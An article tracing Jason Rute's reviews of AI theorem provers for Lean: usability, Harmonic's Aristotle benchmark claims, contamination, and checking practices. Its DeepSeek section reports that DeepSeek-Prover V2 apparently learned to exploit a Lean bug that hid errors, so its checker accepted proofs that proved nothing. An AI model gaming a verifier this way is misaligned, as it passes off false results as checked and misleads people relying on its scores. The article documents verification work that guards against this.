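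Ericson supplied another puzzle as requested, to prove that no positive power of 3 equals a positive power of 2. The proof is short, because one is odd and the other even, but the chatbots kept citing theorems that did not exist. He then spent several hours installing Lean Copilot, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and had to download about 23 GB of files. On a third easy problem, it ran for ten minutes and produced suggestions that did not lead to a proof.

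Huajian Xin, a developer of DeepSeek-Prover, posted his model's correct proof of the puzzle about powers. "I wish you would advertise more," Rute wrote, and asked whether the model would run on a laptop. Xin said this was generally impractical and the full model needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory. Ericson put the cost at about $2,500. Rute was surprised that anyone had recommended a research model to a beginner. He said the exchange illustrated a "huge disconnect between research and users", which would be the subject of his talk the following month.

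### "The Last Mile"

In that talk Rute claimed that the technology was "basically good enough" and that researchers were building the wrong assistants. He described four imaginary users. Alex is a beginner who wants his editor to suggest the next step. Brenda is an expert who wants to work ten times faster. Catherine has a long project and wants a server to fill the gaps in it overnight and formalize parts of her written plan. Doug is a mathematician who wants to test conjectures.

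Rute thought researchers had little reason to serve Lean developers or users. They could publish a score on a benchmark (he had several doubts about benchmarks) and release code that was painful to install. Many users gave up quickly and did not want to sign up for a service or use the command line. Researchers also rarely coordinated with the maintainers of proof assistants, so they often built their systems on modified copies that nobody else used. Rute counted himself among the worst offenders. He gave no examples, but `gptf` had required users to register for a key and had not worked inside mathlib.

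He suggested that Lean users collect easy goals that AI failed to prove, form a group to test new tools, and try a general coding assistant such as Cursor with Claude Sonnet 3.5. He also suggested that developers install AI tactics in Lean's online editor, which needs no setup. His most detailed proposal was a server that would regularly try to replace every `sorry` in public projects with a proof. Several provers would compete, the server would propose each successful proof to the project's owners, and everyone could see how long each proof took and what it cost.

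In the discussion that Rute opened for the talk, the mathematician Terence Tao called this server the most promising approach in the near term. Alex Kontorovich, who was willing to spend grant money on it, asked how to set one up. Adam Topaz said there was no easy way yet, but he and Johan Commelin planned to try. Kontorovich preferred to let users mark the gaps they wanted filled. Morrison saw a circular problem, since users would have no reason to mark gaps until AI agents existed to fill them, and developers could not train the agents without marked gaps. Rute, speaking as a data scientist, wanted to begin with all the gaps.

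### What had changed by late 2026

Catherine's wish has largely come true, at least for people who can pay for a leading AI model. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how Taylor and a colleague put two of their joint papers into Lean within a month in early 2026. More than a dozen mathematicians in their field have since done the same. Taylor had taken a course with about ten hours of classes and thinks he was probably its worst student. Kevin Buzzard, who published the account on his blog, suspects he would not have believed it in 2024.

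Their experience counts against Rute's claim that the technology was already good enough. Taylor recalls that in February 2026 the task was still far from trivial and the code "extremely poor quality". Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that they had to design or find special workflows at first, but that these are now largely unnecessary. Better models seem to have helped them more than better-designed assistants. But Rute's advice to try general coding assistants was sound, because the guide relies on general models working as coding agents. It gives basic prompts for any paper under 150 pages that uses no outside results except those in mathlib.

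Doug is also better off. Two accounts from developers describe how their systems are being used. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that researchers in fields from graph theory to quantum optics use their system, and Best (2026), in *Aristotle, an AI theorem prover using Lean*, showed projects that make heavy use of the prover from his company, Harmonic. Idrissi (2026), a user, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he asks language models for proofs and counterexamples in his own research. He finds them useful, but says they still need "considerable supervision". When an argument looks promising, he has two or three other models look for mistakes and then reads it critically himself. Lean removes only some of this work. Liehr and colleagues warn that it certifies that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the user must still check that the formal statement means the same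 thing as the one in the paper.

Setup is easier, but not yet as easy as Rute wanted. Lean FRO has a web environment that needs no installation, and outside users are testing it. Lean Beam, a set of tools for AI agents, was still a preview in August 2026 and had to be installed separately. Its developers were preparing it for distribution with Lean. Coordination is also unfinished. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians still called for lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government, and for subject experts to guide the building of formal libraries.

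Cost is still a barrier for someone like Ericson, who in 2024 could not afford $20 a month for a better version of Claude. Taylor's instructions are for mathematicians who already subscribe to a leading model.

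## What did he ask of a claimed result, and did others adopt the same checks?

In June 2024 the company Harmonic announced that its prover, Aristotle, had solved 83% of the benchmark miniF2F, a fixed set of 488 competition and school problems in formal language that researchers use to score provers. Sid (2024) posted the news in the channel, in *Aristotle*, and Rute replied within hours that parts of the announcement looked suspicious. He made more complaints in July, after Harmonic had published some of its data and reported 90%. Aidan Swope, whom Rute had advised about HOList in 2020, now worked at Harmonic and answered most of the complaints.

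| Rute's objection or request | Harmonic's answer |
|---|---|
| There was no paper and very little detail | The company wanted to publish one, but the research was moving fast |
| Harmonic had reshuffled the problems into 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for the final test | It wanted to test only on unseen problems; the small sets were random samples, so they were fair but noisy |
| It seemed to have written proofs by hand for the training problems | Such proofs were by now a "vanishing fraction" of the training data |
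| It had rewritten many problems without publishing them | It released all three sets by 12 July |
| It compared scores on its new validation set with other provers' scores on the old one | Random sampling made the comparison unbiased |
| It kept the name "MiniF2F" but renamed the problems, so nobody could match them | Swope added the original problem names within the hour and did not address the benchmark's name |
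| If it published its training proofs, other companies' models would learn from them | It did not plan to publish them |
| How many attempts did Aristotle make at each problem? | Swope could not yet discuss parts of the method |
| How did it use a computer algebra system (a program that manipulates formulas), without which it scored 63%? | None |

The size of the test mattered more than the reshuffling. A score of 83% on 48 problems means 40 solved, with each problem worth about two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the prover's true success rate runs from about 70% to 91%. Random sampling removes bias but not this uncertainty, as Swope acknowledged.

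Rute also disputed Swope's statement that earlier groups had trained on validation problems. He wrote that these groups had let their provers attempt the problems and learn from the successes, but had not given the provers human proofs. He suspected that much of Harmonic's advantage came from better training data. Swope did not doubt that the data would improve other models, but said that producing it was part of the research. By the end of the exchange, Rute had gone "from suspicion to mere annoyance".

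When the discussion stopped in July 2024, Harmonic hadn't published a paper. But Rute had guessed from the start that the company was probably doing good work, and Aristotle later became a public service that Lean users rely on. He also came to accept Harmonic's corrected problems, and in May 2025 he suggested that they might become the official miniF2F if somebody restored the original split between validation and test problems. Justin Asher restored it within hours.

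### Training data that nobody can inspect

Sid had asked Swope whether Aristotle might have already seen solutions to the test problems, and Swope replied that it was hard to know. This problem is called contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data.

Rute discussed how to keep benchmarks out of training data at length in November 2024, after Auguste Poiroux (2024), in *ProofNet fix*, announced a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook exercises. Poiroux planned to release it only on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, because he thought AI companies were more likely to collect training data from GitHub. Rute thought they were just as likely to collect it from Hugging Face. He mentioned canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find a benchmark and filter it out, but thought it might be too late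 for ProofNet.

Poiroux then cited Llemma, an open model whose developers had deliberately left ProofNet out of its training data. Rute (2024) answered in *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs* that this covered only the last stage of training. Llemma's developers had started from a Meta model, and nobody outside Meta could say whether ProofNet was in that model's data or whether it would make a difference. A good score might therefore come from memory. Rute thought people would doubt that the results carried over to new problems, though he did not think this made the benchmark worthless. He admitted to being "more skeptical than most, but not all, other researchers".

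Alex Meiburg tested for memorization directly by giving ChatGPT the first half of a ProofNet problem. It completed the statement almost word for word, including a variable he had not mentioned. Rute wondered whether ChatGPT had searched the web, which Meiburg thought unlikely. Poiroux raised a better objection, that the English statements come from textbooks, so a model can know them without having seen ProofNet. What matters is whether the model has memorized the Lean versions, and Meiburg's test did not settle that.

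Rute proposed using problems that stay hidden, that are new and count only for a short time, or that have no solution anywhere. He also wanted benchmarks to reflect what Lean users care about while avoiding anything they planned to formalize. Meiburg found it hard to picture a problem that met all these conditions. Some of Rute's other remarks were guesses. For example, he said DeepSeek was "probably" training on test problems without realizing it, but he gave no evidence.

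### FrontierMath

Two months later Rute defended FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which others were attacking. OpenAI had announced a score of 25% on it, and people then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had early access to the problems. In *Open open benchmarks*, a discussion started by Ericson (2025), Rute wrote that Epoch AI had made a huge mistake but that people were being "way too hard" on it. They had loosely trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train on other benchmarks, and he asked why they should suddenly stop trusting them. He expected the results to more or less hold up.

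This is compatible with his scepticism in November if he thought accidental leaks were likely but deliberate cheating unlikely. But his comparison with other benchmarks is weak, because it could equally be a reason to distrust those scores. His better argument was that Epoch AI had kept back some problems that OpenAI had never seen, which made an independent test possible. He warned readers not to ask him for too much advice, since he was an AI researcher with conflicts of interest.

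Kevin Buzzard was not persuaded. He had told *Science* that mathematicians were finished if AI could get anywhere on these problems, and he now felt he had been part of a publicity stunt. Joseph Myers, who writes formal versions of Olympiad problems, listed reasons to distrust AI companies in general: they announced results without papers, their benchmark claims often looked overblown on inspection, and they were notorious for taking training material without permission. He preferred contests with new problems that the developers never receive.

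### DeepSeek and the missing error message

On 30 April 2025, Jiang started a thread about DeepSeek-Prover V2 in the channel (Jiang, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*). DeepSeek reported that the model solved 88.9% of the test half of miniF2F and 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems. Rute called it impressive work.

The next day Wang Jingting pointed out that two proofs printed in the paper used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing. Rute agreed, and asked for someone to check all of DeepSeek's published proofs. Pietro Monticone confirmed that the two were incomplete and found a third bad proof among the miniF2F solutions. Thomas Zhu isolated the cause overnight. In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, Zhu (2025) reduced it to a false theorem with a two-line proof.

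`apply?` searches the library for facts that would help prove a goal. If none of them finishes the proof, the tactic lists partial suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally prints a warning about this. But DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which was almost a year old, and in that version this warning did not appear if the proof also introduced a universe level that the theorem's statement did not mention. Introducing such a level is an error, so Lean stopped processing the theorem before it reached the kernel. But Lean hid the error message because it treated the `sorry` as a sign that it had already reported a problem, so the user saw neither a warning nor an error.

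Huajian Xin, who had worked on earlier versions of the prover, explained that DeepSeek's checking program relied on Lean's warning messages. He thought the new version used the same program, which would have accepted a proof if Lean gave no warning. DeepSeek had trained the model by rewarding proofs that passed, and Zhu came to suspect that the model had learned to exploit this flaw. The smaller of DeepSeek's two models kept using an irrelevant function, `Cardinal.toNat`, that triggers the hidden error. Rute had suggested a connection with this function the day before. Zhu had disagreed at first, but then wrote that Rute was right.

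Rute at first overstated the severity of the fault by calling it a "soundness bug", which means that the kernel accepts a false proof. Patrick Massot objected, and Rute withdrew the term and apologized for being "too sensationalist". Kim Morrison described the fault as a bad user-interface bug, since nobody could use the false theorem to prove anything else. She thought anyone running an AI system should check afterwards that the theorem exists in Lean.

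On 5 May Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, set out what the company should do:

- Recheck every proof in four ways and report any change in the scores. DeepSeek should compile the proofs, list the axioms (unproved assumptions) behind each theorem, run the kernel again with a separate program called lean4checker, and compare each theorem with the original problem using software that Rob Lewis had written to grade students' homework.
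- Have George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, verify the solutions to its problems.
- Go through the whole of ProverBench, a new benchmark that DeepSeek had released with the model, and not just the errors that people had reported.
- Avoid creating yet another version of miniF2F.

Not all the checks would have caught this bug. Compiling the file showed nothing wrong, and lean4checker missed the theorem because Lean had never stored it. Asking for the theorem's axioms would have worked, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Most of these ideas came from other people. Eric Wieser had suggested running lean4checker and checking the axioms on 1 May, and Morrison and Lewis had shown that the grading software caught the bug. Rute collected the suggestions in one place and addressed them to the people who could act on them.

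The effect on the scores was small. Each half of miniF2F has 244 problems, so one invalid proof changes a score by 1/244, or 0.41 percentage points. The bad proof was in the validation half, where removing it lowers DeepSeek's count of solved problems from 222 to 221 and its score from 91.0% to 90.6%. Its score of 88.9% on the test half did not change. In Harmonic's sets of 48, one bad proof would have lowered the score by 2.1 points.

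DeepSeek's team never replied in the channel. Xin wrote on 16 May that he had left before his colleagues finished the project, and that the team rarely discussed its work with the public. But the team had already sent its PutnamBench proofs to Tsoukalas, who reported on 3 June that all 49 had passed SafeVerify, a checker by GasStationManager. He also found that two of the 49 problems contained mistakes that made them much too easy, and correcting them reduced the count to 47. InfoQ (2025) had repeated a comment that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". That was true of the two proofs in the paper, which came from the smaller model, but not of the 49.

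In August Rute noticed that DeepSeek had revised its paper to describe the bug. GasStationManager pointed out that the new text described only the smaller model as exploiting it. But the bad miniF2F proof had disappeared from the published files, and the larger model's count in one category had dropped from 18 to 17, so the larger model had probably exploited the bug too.

### Problems that are wrong from the start

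Whenever a new benchmark appeared, Rute asked about mistakes in its problems. In April 2025, Liu announced *CombiBench* (Liu 2025), a set of combinatorics problems. Rute thought it looked nice overall and asked how its makers had checked for errors. Two people had reviewed every problem, but Bhavik Mehta looked at three and found obvious mistakes in two. Myers found at least three problems that used the wrong definition of distance.

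Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, noted that DeepSeek's benchmark, like CombiBench, puts auxiliary definitions above the theorem, which he considered a natural way to state a problem. He then found a ProverBench problem that was false even as stated in English. Meiburg found that about a third of the problems used `axiom`, a command that makes Lean accept a statement without proof. Some of these axioms were false, and a prover can derive anything from a false axiom. Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" such problems and so inflated its score.

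### Other people's questions

Lean users were making some of these checks before Rute reviewed Aristotle. In May 2024, eleven minutes after *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, 2024) announced DeepSeek's first prover, Morrison pointed out an error in one of the paper's examples. The formal version used a square root that rounds down to a whole number, which made the problem trivial.

The same thing happened that July, when Wieser (2024) announced AlphaProof's Olympiad results in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Three of the solved problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "determine all real numbers" with some property. Half an hour after the announcement, Heather Macbeth asked whether the system had found these answers itself or DeepMind had supplied them. Buzzard replied that it had found them, and that otherwise he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds". Floris van Doorn asked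 exactly what AlphaProof had received, and Wieser confirmed that the formal statement had a blank where the answer belonged.

Rute joined 14 hours after the announcement and asked mostly about the search method. He was also more lenient than Macbeth or Buzzard about giving a prover the answer. When Myers had raised the issue about Aristotle in June, Rute thought the practice was fine in a benchmark, as long as nobody then claimed to have solved an Olympiad problem.

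During the DeepSeek affair, Rute asked for a guide to common pitfalls for AI researchers and a standard, community-supported checking tool. Similar resources now exist. Lean's reference manual has a chapter on validating a proof, and Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses a program called comparator to verify solutions automatically. There is no good evidence that either came from Rute's request. Asher had also suggested a separate checking package in the same discussion, and Lewis's grading software already did much of this checking.

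The leaderboard meets some of the conditions Rute set in 2024. Its organizers review new problems carefully and choose ones that Lean users would recognize as hard. They usually drop a problem if Aristotle can solve it in a single query. But they prefer problems that have a published solution in ordinary language, and Rute had warned that such problems test translation more than discovery. His warning matters less for this leaderboard because it is meant to measure formalization.

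### Checking AI-written Lean in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard explained how to judge such code. He asked whether the Lean statement matches the paper's claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the same four questions.

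These checks are close to those in Rute's to-do list, except that Buzzard asks for a different kernel, while lean4checker reran Lean's own. Buzzard puts checking the statement first. In one of his examples, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code come with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. The code can also be hard to compile. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Buzzard could not compile it until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores.

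The checks are well known, but people do not always carry them out. Buzzard wrote in November that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody had yet answered all four questions, though he had no reason to expect failures. Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, applied the checks to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

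The demand for a second kernel has become more urgent since 2025, when Rute and the others could treat the kernel as safe, because AI agents have become good at finding bugs in it. Lean now includes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and, if the user asks, with four others (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being told to try.

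A Lean version of a proof does not by itself show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI can change an argument while translating it, and that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the written one. They object to using Lean as evidence for the written proof. A formal theorem can still be true when its proof differs from the paper's.

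People also still expect experts to examine proofs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post, offers a wager that a flawed AI proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced users on the Lean Zulip.

### Reviewing rivals

Rute was building provers throughout these reviews, which helped him. He knew that a prover will use any loophole it finds, because his team's Graph2Tac had come across a false axiom that they had not thought to check for.

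He was also judging competitors. In the Aristotle thread he noted that almost every transformer prover used a pretrained model that might have seen the test problems, and he named a baseline from his own paper as the exception. He may already have been at Mistral when he wrote the DeepSeek list, which doesn't mention an employer.

Rute's conduct in the DeepSeek case does not suggest he was trying to harm a rival. On 6 May 2025 Buzzard was about to give a talk in Oxford and asked how many PutnamBench problems the model had really solved. He had "about 40" on his slide. Tsoukalas had not finished checking and DeepSeek had not replied, but Rute told Buzzard the final number would probably be very close to 49.
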